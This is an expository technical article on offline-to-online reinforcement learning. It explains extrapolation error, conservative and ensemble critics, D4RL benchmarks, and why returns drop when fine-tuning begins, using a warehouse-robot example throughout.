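# Robustness of offline-to-online reinforcement learning under distribution shift

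## Training on logged data, then learning from live interaction

Reinforcement learning generally means learning from rewards by trial and error. Offline-to-online reinforcement learning replaces much of that trial and error with records of earlier trials, and it trains a controller in two phases. In pretraining, a learning algorithm produces a controller from a fixed record of past behaviour, without acting in the environment. In online fine-tuning, the controller acts in its environment and the algorithm keeps improving it with the new experience.

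The operators of a four-legged robot that carries parcels round a warehouse might have a log of every step it took during a year under a hand-written controller. They want a faster gait, but training a neural network from scratch on the robot could mean a month of falls. So they train a new controller on the log, install it, and let it keep learning on the job. The new controller soon brings the robot into postures that are rare in the log, where its training doesn't guarantee sensible behaviour. In this field, robustness means keeping the skill gained in pretraining through that change in data.

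### States, actions, returns and the critic

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, write as $(\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, T, d_0, r, \gamma)$. For the robot, a state $s \in \mathcal{S}$ is the set of joint angles, joint speeds and body tilt at one instant, and an action $a \in \mathcal{A}$ is a set of motor torques. The transition probabilities $T(s' \mid s, a)$ give the chance of each next state $s'$. They depend only on the present state and action, which is what "Markov" means. The distribution of starting postures is $d_0$. The engineers choose the reward $r(s,a)$, a number such as forward speed minus a penalty for energy use, with a large deduction for a fall.

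The controller is a policy $\pi(a \mid s)$, which gives the probability of each action in each state. Its return is the sum of rewards along a run, $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps ahead counts for about 37% of an immediate one, so for a robot that acts 50 times a second, a fall two seconds away still affects the return substantially. The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

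Most algorithms in this field also learn a critic, or Q-function. $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows $\pi$ from then on. It obeys the Bellman equation:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \, \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim T,\; a' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s')}\big[Q^\pi(s',a')\big].$$

Nobody knows $T$ for a real robot, so a neural network $Q_\theta$ stands in for the true function and learns from recorded transitions $(s, a, r, s')$. For each transition the algorithm computes a temporal-difference (TD) target,

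$$y = r + \gamma\, Q_{\bar\theta}(s', a'), \qquad a' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s'),$$

and adjusts $\theta$ to shrink the squared gap between $Q_\theta(s,a)$ and $y$. Here $\bar\theta$ is a slowly updated copy of the critic's own parameters. The reward $r$ comes from the record. The second term is the critic's own guess, and it concerns an action $a'$ that the current policy picks, whatever the robot really did next. Most of what goes wrong in offline-to-online RL goes wrong in that second term.

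Actor-critic training alternates between moving the critic towards its targets and moving the policy (the actor) towards actions to which the critic assigns higher values. In the online version that Levine and colleagues set out, the robot acts for a while and adds the transitions to a store called the replay buffer. The algorithm then updates the critic and actor on random batches from the buffer, and the cycle repeats. Old transitions stay useful because the algorithm chooses $a'$ afresh each time. Algorithms that can learn from another policy's data in this way are called "off-policy".

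Soft actor-critic (SAC), the usual online algorithm, is an off-policy method. It maximises return plus a bonus for randomness in the policy, so the robot keeps trying different actions. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, used it to train a real four-legged robot to walk.

### Why untried actions look too good

An off-policy algorithm can fail when its replay buffer is filled with the year of records and data collection is switched off, even though it should in principle be able to learn from logs alone. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, trained SAC only on logged data from an expert policy for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The learned policies earned negative returns while their critics predicted very large positive ones. Larger datasets did not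 fix this, which rules out ordinary overfitting as the explanation.

Suppose that in some posture the robot's log contains only short strides, worth about 10 each. The critic has to extrapolate the value of a kick that was never tried, and its estimate might be 4 or 25. If it is 4, the actor keeps to short strides. If it is 25, the actor shifts towards the kick, and the estimate enters the TD target for the previous posture, so the error spreads back through the whole gait. Maximisation therefore selects overestimates. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) named this problem extrapolation error in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*.

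Kumar, Tucker and colleagues also bound its growth. Write $\zeta_k$ for the critic's total error after $k$ rounds of updates and $\delta_k$ for the error that round $k$ adds. Then

$$\zeta_k(s,a) \le \delta_k(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\zeta_{k-1}(s',a')\big].$$

If each round adds an error of at most $\delta$, the total error can approach $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, which is $100\delta$ when $\gamma = 0.99$. The per-round error is likely to be large where the log has no data, because training never reduces the error there.

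A robot that could act would try the kick, fall over, and record the bad reward, but one that learns only from a log can't correct its mistake this way. Adding live data to an unmodified algorithm doesn't necessarily fix the problem. *AWAC* (Nair, Dalal and colleagues, 2020) reports a test in which SAC with access to prior data did about as well as SAC without it.

### Pessimistic values, or staying near the log

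Offline algorithms deal with extrapolation error mainly by lowering the value estimates of poorly covered actions or by keeping the policy near actions in the log.

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) takes the first route. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to the critic's loss,

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal{D},\, a \sim \mu}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim \mathcal{D}}[Q(s,a)]\Big),$$

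which pushes values down for actions that the learned policy favours (the distribution $\mu$) and up for actions in the dataset $\mathcal{D}$. With a large enough $\alpha$, the critic's average value for the policy is, with high probability, a lower bound on the true one. (Training several critics and penalising their disagreement is another form of pessimism.)

Implicit Q-learning (IQL) removes the untried action from the TD target. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) replaces $Q(s',a')$ with a state value $V(s')$ fitted to the better logged actions. It then trains the policy to imitate logged actions, with more weight on those with estimated values above $V$.

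TD3+BC changes the actor in TD3, an online actor-critic algorithm with a deterministic policy. In *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Fujimoto and Gu (2021) train the actor to maximise $\lambda Q(s,\pi(s)) - (\pi(s)-a)^2$, where the second term penalises any departure from the logged action $a$.

All of this makes sense for a policy that engineers will freeze, but less so for one they will keep training, because the low values and the pull towards the log discourage good untried actions as much as bad ones. *Adaptive Replay Buffer for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this conservatism as a bottleneck during fine-tuning because it inhibits the exploration that would find better behaviour.

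### Two shifts that go by one name

Papers in this literature use "distribution shift" in two senses and switch between them. Wen, Yu and colleagues (2023) name both in *Towards Robust Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning via Uncertainty and Smoothness*.

During pretraining, the shift is between the behaviour policy that produced the log (here the hand-written controller) and the learned policy, and it affects only actions. Every TD target uses a next state $s'$ from the log, so the critic evaluates unfamiliar torques only in familiar postures.

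*A Simple Unified Uncertainty-Guided Framework for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that during fine-tuning the shift is between the logged data and the newly collected data, and that the states now differ too. Lee, Seo and colleagues (2021) measured this shift in *Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning via Balanced Replay and Pessimistic Q-Ensemble*. They trained a variational autoencoder, a network that can be used to estimate how likely a state-action pair is under the data, on a HalfCheetah dataset of random movements. They then compared the logged pairs with pairs that a CQL agent collected after pretraining on the same log. The two sets of likelihoods differed clearly, though the simulator and the rewards were the same.

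Successful pretraining makes the second shift larger. Lee and colleagues note that CQL can learn to run from a log of random flailing. An agent that runs visits states that a flailing one never reaches. A robot trained on a narrow log from a single controller can also easily stray outside the data.

Levine and colleagues analyze how much unfamiliar states can matter in the worst case for the simpler problem of imitation. Suppose a policy runs for $H$ steps and chooses the wrong action with probability $\epsilon$ on the states it trained on. If it trained on logged states, the best available bound on its expected number of mistakes grows as $H^2\epsilon$, because one mistake can carry the robot to places where it keeps making more. If it trained on states that it visits itself, the bound grows as $H\epsilon$. For $H = 1{,}000$ and $\epsilon = 0.001$, the first expression gives 1,000 mistakes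 and the second gives one. Real robots seldom do as badly as the worst case, but the comparison shows how much live data can help.

A good score for a frozen policy is evidence that an algorithm handled the first shift, but it gives no evidence of how further updates on new data will change the policy.

Neither shift requires the environment to change. *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2025) describes the process in two steps. An offline algorithm first turns the dataset into a pretrained policy, $\pi_0 = A_{\text{off}}(\mathcal{D})$. An online algorithm with access to the MDP $\mathcal{M}$ then turns $\pi_0$ into the final policy after $N$ iterations, $\pi_N = A_{\text{on}}(\mathcal{M}, \mathcal{D}, \pi_0)$. $\mathcal{M}$ is the same in both phases, and we assume this here unless stated otherwise. A change in $\mathcal{M}$, such as a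 robot's motor wearing down or its floor being replaced, is an additional problem.

### D4RL and its scores

Most of the evidence comes from *D4RL*, a benchmark that Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020) built for offline RL. Each task pairs a dataset, typically of a million steps, with a simulator for testing the trained policy. Offline-to-online researchers pretrain on the dataset and then use the simulator as the live environment. They repeatedly use four groups of tasks.

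| Domain | Task | Main datasets | What a score of 100 stands for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion (HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d) | Run or hop forward | random, medium, medium-replay, medium-expert | A SAC agent's return |
| AntMaze | Walk a four-legged robot through a maze, with a reward only at the goal | three maze sizes; "play" and "diverse" versions of the larger two | An estimate of the maximum possible |
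| Adroit | Use a simulated hand to turn a pen, open a door, hammer a nail or move a ball | human, cloned, expert | A policy cloned from human demonstrations and improved with RL |
| Kitchen | Use a robot arm on a microwave, kettle, light and cabinet | complete, partial, mixed | An estimate of the maximum possible |

The locomotion datasets are named for how their data was produced. "Random" comes from an untrained policy, and "medium" comes from a SAC agent whose training stopped early. "Medium-replay" contains everything in that agent's replay buffer when training stopped, and "medium-expert" mixes equal parts of expert data and poorer data. AntMaze and Kitchen test what Fu and colleagues call stitching. The log may hold a route from A to B and another from B to C, and the agent has to combine them to get from A to C. In Adroit, the "human" datasets contain only 25 demonstrations per task.

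To compare tasks, Fu and colleagues rescale returns:

$$100\,\frac{J - J_{\text{rand}}}{J_{\text{ref}} - J_{\text{rand}}},$$

where $J$ is the tested policy's average return, $J_{\text{rand}}$ is a random policy's and $J_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference expert's. A random policy therefore scores 0 and the expert scores 100. If the random policy's return is 200 and the expert's is 4,200, a policy with a return of 2,600 scores 60. Scores can go below 0 or above 100. The same change in score can mean different things on different tasks. On AntMaze, the score is close to the percentage of attempts that reach the goal, so a drop of 20 points means about 20 more failures per 100 attempts. On HalfCheetah, the same drop may mean only slower running.

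Scores also depend on the dataset version. In *Minari*, Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues (2026) still call D4RL the default offline benchmark, but its datasets depend on simulator software that nobody maintains. They regenerated the AntMaze, Adroit and Kitchen data on current software, so the new data differ from the old. Their separate locomotion collection uses stronger experts, with 1.34 times D4RL's reference return on HalfCheetah and 1.49 times on Walker2d, so a HalfCheetah return worth 100 in D4RL would score about 75 there. The Kitchen labels also need checking, because Fu and colleagues say that some "partial" runs solve the whole task and no "mixed" run does, while Younis and colleagues say the reverse.

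### Why anyone fine-tunes a policy that already works

The simplest reason to continue learning from live interaction is that the log limits what pretraining can learn. If the warehouse controller never trotted, pretraining may be unable to reveal that trotting earns more reward. Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add that a frozen policy cannot correct itself in unfamiliar states, and that conditions may change after data collection ends.

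Pretrained policies are also less dependable than their averages suggest. Fujimoto and Gu looked at the worst of ten test episodes for each trained policy. With online training the worst episode was typically close to the mean, whereas every offline algorithm they tried, their own included, produced policies with some far worse runs. A video-game agent in *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models* (2024) shows the same weakness. Its final round of imitation used only demonstrations that reached a certain target, yet about 10% of its own runs missed it. After online fine-tuning nearly all succeeded. (The fine-tuning there used preferences between runs, so the case supports live practice in general more than any particular critic-based method.)

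Learning online from scratch can take millions of steps even on relatively simple tasks, according to Haarnoja and colleagues. Where rewards are rare, the learner may hardly find any. On Adroit and AntMaze, Fu and colleagues found that many offline methods outperformed SAC trained online in the simulator.

Evidence from outside simulators is thinner. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), a survey, cites reported benefits in industrial deployments but finds little systematic understanding of how offline-to-online methods behave when the domain shifts. Whether the risk is acceptable depends largely on who is harmed when the policy performs badly. Levine and colleagues rule out treating patients with a partially trained policy. Warehouse operators can tolerate some failures, which are likely to come early because returns often drop below the pretrained level soon after online updates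 begin.

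## Why performance falls when online learning begins

When a robot's return drops after online learning begins, whether it recovers matters more than how far it falls. *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data* (Zhou, Peng et al., 2025) distinguishes the two outcomes as unlearning and forgetting. Unlearning is a drop at the start of fine-tuning from which the agent may recover. Forgetting destroys the pretrained skill to the point where further online training can hardly restore it.

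Their own runs on a Kitchen task included both. They pretrained with three algorithms and then fine-tuned on new data only. CQL and IQL fell to nearly 0% success and stayed there. Cal-QL, a variant of CQL that keeps the learned policy's value estimates from falling below the behaviour policy's values, also fell but recovered, though it struggled to exceed its pretrained score.

Other drops are brief. In *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026), all 24 runs regained their starting score within 38,000 online steps, and the median run needed 12,000. At 50 actions a second, the warehouse robot would take about 13 minutes for 38,000 steps and 4 minutes for 12,000. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL* (2025), an IQL agent on Hopper also dropped sharply, recovered later and ended above its starting level,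 but that run lasted a million steps, which would take the robot five and a half hours.

While the return is still low, an operator can't tell from the curve alone which kind of drop this is. Zhou and colleagues therefore also track the KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the pretrained policy and the current one, separately on logged states and newly collected ones. In runs that dipped and recovered quickly, the policy changed a lot on logged states and only slightly on new ones. That makes sense in AntMaze, where the log covers almost the whole maze and the live task has a single goal, so forgetting how to walk in far corners doesn't hurt performance on that task. When CQL and Cal-QL were fine-tuned without the log, their policies changed much more on the new states.

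### Values that are too high at unseen states

*Fine-Tuning without Performance Degradation* (Wang, White and White, 2025) states that offline algorithms such as CQL make values conservative only at states in the offline dataset. The network also outputs values for other states, but nothing in pretraining corrects them.

A toy example from the literature has a state $s_0$ with two actions. The pretrained policy takes the better action, $a_0$. The other action, $a_1$, leads to a state $s_1$ that never occurs in the offline data, and the critic happens to overestimate the value of $s_1$. The error is harmless until the agent tries $a_1$ while exploring. The next update of $Q(s_0,a_1)$ uses the inflated value in its TD target, which raises the estimate for $a_1$. The policy then switches to $a_1$, and the return falls until experience in $s_1$ brings the estimates down.

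It doesn't take much. Let $a_0$ be worth 10, with a correct estimate, and let the estimate for $a_1$ start at 5. The critic wrongly values $s_1$ at 15. With no reward on the way and a discount factor of 0.99, the target for $a_1$ is 14.85. If each update closes a tenth of the gap, then after $n$ updates

$$Q_n(s_0,a_1) = 14.85 - 9.85 \times 0.9^n.$$

This gives 9.62 after six updates and 10.14 after seven, so seven updates make the worse action look better. An off-policy algorithm can make all seven updates from a single exploratory step by replaying it.

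The calculation holds the wrong value of 15 fixed. If training also moved it towards a true value of 0 at the same rate, the estimate for $a_1$ would peak at about 7.9 and $a_0$ would still have the higher estimate. Whether the return drops therefore depends on how quickly the error spreads backwards compared with how quickly new experience removes it.

Wang and colleagues also checked whether a real agent moves towards actions with high initial values. They pretrained on expert data with InAC, an offline algorithm whose target policy gives no probability to actions that the behaviour policy never takes. They saved a copy $q_0$ of the pretrained critic, drew 1,000 states from the log, and fine-tuned the policy with SAC for 10,000 steps, by which point its return had generally fallen. For each state they then computed

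$$d(s) = q_0(s, a_{\text{new}}) - q_0(s, a_{\text{old}}),$$

where $a_{\text{old}}$ comes from the pretrained policy and $a_{\text{new}}$ from the fine-tuned one. A positive $d$ means that the policy has moved to an action to which the pretrained critic already gave a higher value. Since InAC had not selected these actions despite their values, Wang and colleagues infer that they lie outside the data. SAC moved towards such actions, while an agent that continued with InAC generally didn't.

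This supports the overestimation account, though somewhat indirectly. The 1,000 states all come from the log, so the check concerns overvalued actions at familiar states, whereas the toy example concerns an overvalued state. Any algorithm that maximises a critic will also tend to produce positive $d$, whether the critic is right or wrong, so it is the accompanying fall in return that suggests the critic was wrong here. Missing old data, a common explanation for such drops, can't have caused this one, because SAC started with the whole log in its replay buffer.

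### Values that are too low, and spread

The opposite error changes the policy just as fast. If the target for the good action is wrongly 0, its estimate after $n$ updates is $10 \times 0.9^n$. The estimate is 5.31 after six updates and 4.78 after seven, so the policy switches to the rival action, whose estimate is still 5.

Zhou and colleagues argue that performance falls with pessimistic critics because their value estimates enter a "downward spiral". The first online episodes bring the agent to unfamiliar states and actions. To compute TD targets there, the algorithm uses the pretrained critic's value for the next step, which is often unfamiliar too, and pessimistic pretraining has pushed such values down. The update then passes the low value on to the new state-action pair. If CQL or Cal-QL is still used online, its conservative penalty lowers the values of unseen actions further with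 every batch, and there are only a few new episodes to counteract it. On Kitchen tasks, values for all three algorithms sank in this way, and the policy had lost its skill by the time they rose again.

To find where the critic goes wrong, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Cal-QL on the Kitchen "partial" task with 0, 5, 10 or 25% logged data in each training batch. The TD error stayed small on online data at every setting, but it grew on logged data as the logged share shrank, and the average value on logged data diverged. CQL and IQL gave similar results.

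The online TD error measures only the gap between the critic's estimate and its TD target, so it can be small even when the estimate is wrong. For example, if the critic assigns 0 to both the current and the next step, and the reward is 0, the TD error is zero even when the true value is 10. A team that plots only its training loss could therefore see a low loss throughout the spiral. To detect the damage, the team has to set aside a batch of logged transitions and evaluate the critic on them, even if it never trains on them again.

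The severity varies a lot between settings. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned without the logged data. In one group of settings, the TD loss on that data exceeded 1,000 during the first 100,000 steps and the values diverged. In another group, the loss peaked near 100 and the values did not diverge.

Pessimism probably isn't the whole explanation, since IQL's values also sank and it has no conservative penalty. Zhou and colleagues themselves describe it as "not conservative at all" in an appendix. Its values may have sunk because IQL never evaluates the policy it learns. Luo, Xie and colleagues (2024) note in *Optimistic Critic Reconstruction and Constrained Fine-Tuning for General Offline-to-Online RL* that IQL's values belong to the behaviour policy or to some unknown policy. If that policy is worse than the learned one, the values will be too low even without deliberate pessimism.

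A second awkward result comes from an attempt to give the critic time to settle. Zhou and colleagues froze the policy for the first 10,000 or 30,000 steps and trained only the critic. The return still dipped once the policy started to learn. (Warm-up, in which the frozen policy collects data before any updates at all, did keep the values from collapsing, but a short dip remained.)

### An actor and a critic that disagree

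A critic can be far too low on average without doing any harm. SAC moves the policy towards

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \exp\big(Q(s,a)/\tau\big),$$

where $\tau$ sets the amount of randomness. Adding the same number to the values of all actions in a state leaves this policy unchanged. The differences between actions matter, and offline algorithms can leave differences that the pretrained policy doesn't follow.

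Removing an offline algorithm's penalty can change the policy sharply, even if the critic stays the same and the agent has visited no new states. TD3+BC, for example, penalises the actor for deviating from the logged action. Suppose there is one action dimension from −1 to 1, the logged action is 0, and the critic's value rises by 2 per unit. With a weight of $\lambda = 0.1$ on the critic, the actor maximises $0.2a - a^2$ and chooses $a = 0.1$. If an online algorithm then drops the penalty, the actor maximises the same critic's value by choosing $a = 1$.

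Yu and Zhang (2023) isolated this effect in *Actor-Critic Alignment for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*. They pretrained agents on Hopper's "medium" data, then froze the critic and updated only the actor, using states from the "random" dataset to stand in for unfamiliar online data. Within 10,000 updates, the score fell below its pretrained level for agents pretrained with SAC plus an imitation term, CQL or AWAC, and it fell most with AWAC. Since the critic was frozen and the agent collected no new data, bad TD targets during fine-tuning can't have caused the drop.

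Plots of the critic's values along each of the three action dimensions at sampled states showed that the critic often preferred a different action from the policy's, even at states from the pretraining data. The critic was then replaced with one built from the policy itself, $Q(s,a) = Z(s) + \log \pi_0(a \mid s)$, where $\pi_0$ is the pretrained policy and $Z(s)$ is a learned baseline. With this critic, the score held under actor-only updates after SAC pretraining and declined more slowly after CQL.

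The design somewhat exaggerates the shift, since a competent policy doesn't start out in the states a poor one visits. The plots at familiar states matter more here because they show that the disagreement exists before any shift in the data.

Luo and colleagues divide the problem into two mismatches between the offline and online algorithms. An evaluation mismatch arises when the online algorithm computes values by a different rule. For example, switching from CQL to SAC removes the pessimistic penalty, and the values often jump upwards. An improvement mismatch arises when the policy update changes, as it does after pretraining with TD3+BC or AWAC, which both tie the policy to logged actions. Pretraining with IQL leads to both mismatches.

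Their test of the remedies suggests that low values aren't the entire problem. They re-estimated the pretrained policy's values without pessimism, then trained the policy with SAC and TD3 on the result. Performance declined sharply and didn't recover, whether they kept the new critic fixed or let it learn. Performance stayed stable when they adjusted the critic to match the policy's own preferences.

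A useful quantity to log is the gap between the critic's value for the policy's own action and its highest value for any other candidate action in the same state. If the gap is large before fine-tuning, the first actor updates will move the policy, so practitioners should check whether the critic is right.

### A few very large errors

In *Tackling Heavy-Tailed Q-Value Bias in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined the full distribution of the critic's error, rather than treating it as having one size or direction. For each online state-action pair, they calculated the error as the critic's estimate minus the return measured from rollouts, so a positive error means overestimation. They summarised the distribution with kurtosis, the average fourth power of the deviation from the mean divided by the squared variance. Kurtosis is 3 for a normal distribution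 and larger when extreme values are more common.

These are results from Walker2d "medium" after 100,000 online steps. ENOTO is an offline-to-online method that uses an ensemble of critics, and PEX keeps a frozen copy of the pretrained policy alongside one that learns.

| Algorithm used online | Mean error | Standard deviation | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | −55 | 234 | 8.3 |
| IQL | −88 | 100 | 8.7 |
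| TD3+BC | −11 | 107 | 8.4 |
| Cal-QL | 55 | 109 | 8.5 |
| PEX | 79 | 146 | 8.5 |
| ENOTO | 6 | 123 | 9.0 |

ENOTO's errors have a mean of only 6 but a standard deviation of 123. Under the usual squared loss, a few bad estimates can dominate an update, because a TD error of 300 adds 900 times as much to the loss as an error of 10 and produces a gradient 30 times as large at the network's output.

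Guo and colleagues trace the large errors partly to distance from the logged data. They measured distance in two ways, with a classifier trained to distinguish online pairs from logged ones and by the distance to the nearest logged pairs. On Hopper, the rank correlation between distance and error was 0.54 with the classifier and 0.44 with the nearest pairs. On Walker2d, it was 0.40 and 0.25. These correlations are moderate, so distance can help pick out suspicious states but won't identify them reliably.

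The label "heavy-tailed" fits some algorithms better than others. In the strict sense, it means that the chance of an error larger than $t$ falls off as $t^{-\alpha}$, with a smaller $\alpha$ giving more extreme errors. Guo and colleagues fitted $\alpha = 1.96$ for Cal-QL and 10.19 for PEX. Errors twice as large are therefore about four times rarer for Cal-QL, but over a thousand times rarer for PEX. Both distributions have high kurtosis, but only Cal-QL's tail is heavy enough to be a major concern.

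They also tried to show that extreme errors cause instability by adding random noise to the value estimates of two otherwise identical agents, Gaussian for one and heavy-tailed Cauchy for the other. The Cauchy agent had larger, growing errors and a lower final score. They describe the two noises as having the same mean and standard deviation, but a true Cauchy distribution has neither, so the comparison can't separate the effect of heavier tails from that of more noise. The published error distributions also start at 50,000 steps, after many early drops are over. Heavy tails look like a plausible cause of unstable fine-tuning in general, but the evidence that they start the initial fall is weaker.

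Some robotics researchers already account for noisy critics in practice. When Patil, Nakamoto and colleagues (2026) fine-tune robot policies in *OGPO*, they reduce the variance of Q-values to limit over-exploitation of the critic.

### Do the accounts of over- and underestimation conflict?

These studies mostly describe different experiments. Wang and colleagues kept the offline data in the replay buffer, switched from InAC to SAC, and studied running and hopping tasks. Zhou and colleagues removed the offline data, kept the pessimistic algorithms running, and studied the Kitchen tasks. Guo and colleagues found that, on a single task, offline algorithms that kept running online tended to underestimate values, while methods built for the transition tended to overestimate them.

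The same algorithm can both underestimate and overestimate values. Cal-QL's value estimates fell in the Kitchen runs without logged data, but on Walker2d they were too high by 55 on average. The task and the training recipe both differ between these results, so we can't tell which of the two changes the direction of the error.

The one real disagreement is about what a critic pretrained with CQL outputs at states outside its dataset. Wang and colleagues say it is conservative only at states in the dataset, while Zhou and colleagues expect low values at state-action pairs outside it too. Either could be true of a given network, because CQL's penalty is applied at states in the dataset and its effect elsewhere depends on how the network extrapolates. It seems reasonable to expect low values near the dataset and unpredictable ones far from it, but neither group measured this directly.

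*Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, when training moves from CQL to SAC, a larger pessimism coefficient makes the drop more severe. This result fits both explanations. More pessimism means that lower values spread through the TD targets, which fits underestimation. It also means that values jump further upward when SAC removes the penalty, which is the mismatch that Luo and colleagues describe. A plot of the average value over the first few thousand updates would help to separate the two explanations.

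The direction of the error may matter more for recovery than for the drop itself. An agent tries the actions it overvalues and so collects data that expose the mistake, but it avoids the actions it undervalues and may never collect the data needed to correct them. An experiment by Wang and colleagues fits this pattern. They pretrained with ensembles of critics and used the lowest estimate as the target, so adding critics made the values more pessimistic. On HalfCheetah and Walker2d, ten critics produced values that were far too low, and the return fell quickly and had not recovered after 700,000 steps. With two critics the drop was also severe, but the agent then learned faster and reached a better policy. Ten critics did better on Hopper, where their initial values were in a similar range to those of the smaller ensembles. Across these runs, fine-tuning went better when the initial estimates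 were closer to the true returns, whether they were too high or too low.

### What the critic doesn't explain

If wrong values cause the drop, holding the critic steady should prevent it. *ANCHOR* (Cho, Im and colleagues, 2026) tested this by penalising changes in the critic's preferences between actions relative to the pretrained critic. A heavier penalty slowed these changes, but performance still collapsed. In separate runs with CQL, removing the logged data from training produced a sharp early drop on most tasks. This agrees with Zhou and colleagues about what triggers the drop but does not establish how it happens.

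They also looked for signs in the critic during the first 30,000 steps that could warn of a collapse. They measured how often the current critic preferred the new policy's action to the pretrained policy's when the critic from the end of training preferred the pretrained policy's. They also measured the size of these disagreements and the volatility of the critic's updates. No measure tracked the collapses consistently across the four tasks, because some rose without a collapse and some collapses occurred without a rise.

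This is the best available evidence against a purely critic-based account, but the runs used only three random seeds. Two of the measures also treat the final critic's values as correct, though they may be wrong for states from early training. Measured returns would have been a stronger reference. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that critic instability may still contribute to the drop.

What did reduce the collapses was a penalty that kept the actor near the pretrained policy early on. They offer a bound to explain why. Let $e(s,a)$ be the absolute error of the critic, let $d$ and $d'$ be the distributions of state-action pairs that two policies visit, and let all values lie between $-Q_{\max}$ and $Q_{\max}$. Then

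$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{d}[e] - \mathbb{E}_{d'}[e]\big| \le 2\,Q_{\max}\,\|d - d'\|_1.$$

If $Q_{\max}$ is 100 and the two distributions differ by 0.1 in total, the average error differs by at most 20. A critic that is accurate where the pretrained policy goes is also fairly accurate for any policy that visits nearly the same places. By this reasoning, restraining the actor helps because it keeps the agent where the critic is reliable, so the penalty's success doesn't rule out critic error as a cause of the performance drop.

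Cho and colleagues infer that similar policies visit similar states by assuming that small changes in the policy cause proportionally small changes in where the agent goes. Some tasks violate this assumption. For example, a gripper that closes a centimetre too early may drop the parcel every time. Zhou and colleagues make the same point about sparse rewards, where a minor change in action can turn success into failure. They conclude that no method without the log can avoid an initial dip in every environment.

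Even with a perfect critic, a policy may get worse before it gets better. Wang and colleagues blended a near-optimal pretrained policy with the final policy that SAC reached after fine-tuning. A mix of 70% pretrained and 30% final scored close to random, and the score became near-optimal again only when the final policy's share passed about 80%. The dip was smaller with a policy pretrained on "medium" data. These results show that policies between two good ones can perform poorly, but learning needn't follow a straight line between the two, so they don't prove that a deep drop is unavoidable.

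### Finding the cause of a particular drop

Several checks need the true value of a state-action pair. A team can estimate it by holding the policy fixed and summing the discounted rewards that follow the pair. With a discount factor of 0.99, the next 500 steps, or ten seconds for the robot, account for more than 99% of the total weight. SAC's values include a bonus for randomness, so the sum must include that bonus too.

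| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Values rise while returns fall | Overestimation at unseen states or actions | Compare estimates with measured returns on new data, and compute $d(s)$ with a saved copy of the pretrained critic |
| Values sink while online TD error stays small | Downward spiral | Measure values and TD error on a reserved batch of logged data |
| The policy moves sharply in its first updates | Actor-critic mismatch | Freeze the critic, update a copy of the actor, and test it in a simulator |
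| The average error is near zero but values swing | A few very large errors | Plot the whole error distribution, including its extremes |
| Returns fall with no clear change in the critic | Policy drift in a sensitive task | Track KL divergence from the pretrained policy on new states |

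## Pretraining with an ensemble that penalises disagreement

A single critic outputs one number for an action, whether the log contains ten thousand examples of it or none. Training several critics on the same log, each a separate network with its own random starting weights, gives a rough way to tell these cases apart. Training fits all the critics to the same rewards on logged actions, so their outputs for those actions end up close together. Each network extrapolates in its own way on unlogged actions because it has no data to fit there. The spread of the critics' outputs serves as a measure of uncertainty.

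Suppose that five critics value two of the warehouse robot's actions in the same posture, and that the log contains only the first action.

| Action | Five critics' values | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean minus standard deviation | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short stride | 9, 10, 10, 10, 11 | 10 | 0.6 | 9.4 | 9 |
| Kick | 4, 8, 12, 16, 25 | 13 | 7.2 | 5.8 | 4 |

The kick has the higher mean, but the stride wins once the values include a penalty for disagreement. One way to apply the penalty is to subtract a multiple of the standard deviation,

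$$Q_{\text{pess}}(s,a) = \bar{Q}(s,a) - \beta\,\sigma(s,a), \qquad \sigma(s,a) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{N}\textstyle\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(Q_i(s,a) - \bar{Q}(s,a)\big)^2},$$

where $\bar Q$ is the mean of the $N$ critics. Another is to take the lowest of the $N$ values, which needs no $\beta$. CQL, by contrast, pushes down whatever the learned policy favours, regardless of how well the critics can predict it. With an ensemble, an untried stride that lies between two logged ones may lose almost nothing.

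The two penalties can produce different rankings. Suppose two critics assign a trot values of 11 and 31, and both assign a stride a value of 10, so both rate the trot higher. Taking the minimum keeps the trot ahead (11 against 10), but subtracting two standard deviations from the mean puts it behind (1 against 10).

### The number of critics as a dial

An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, showed how well taking the minimum over critics works on its own. SAC normally uses the lower of two critics' estimates. Their version, SAC-N, uses the minimum over $N$ critics in both the TD target and the actor's objective.

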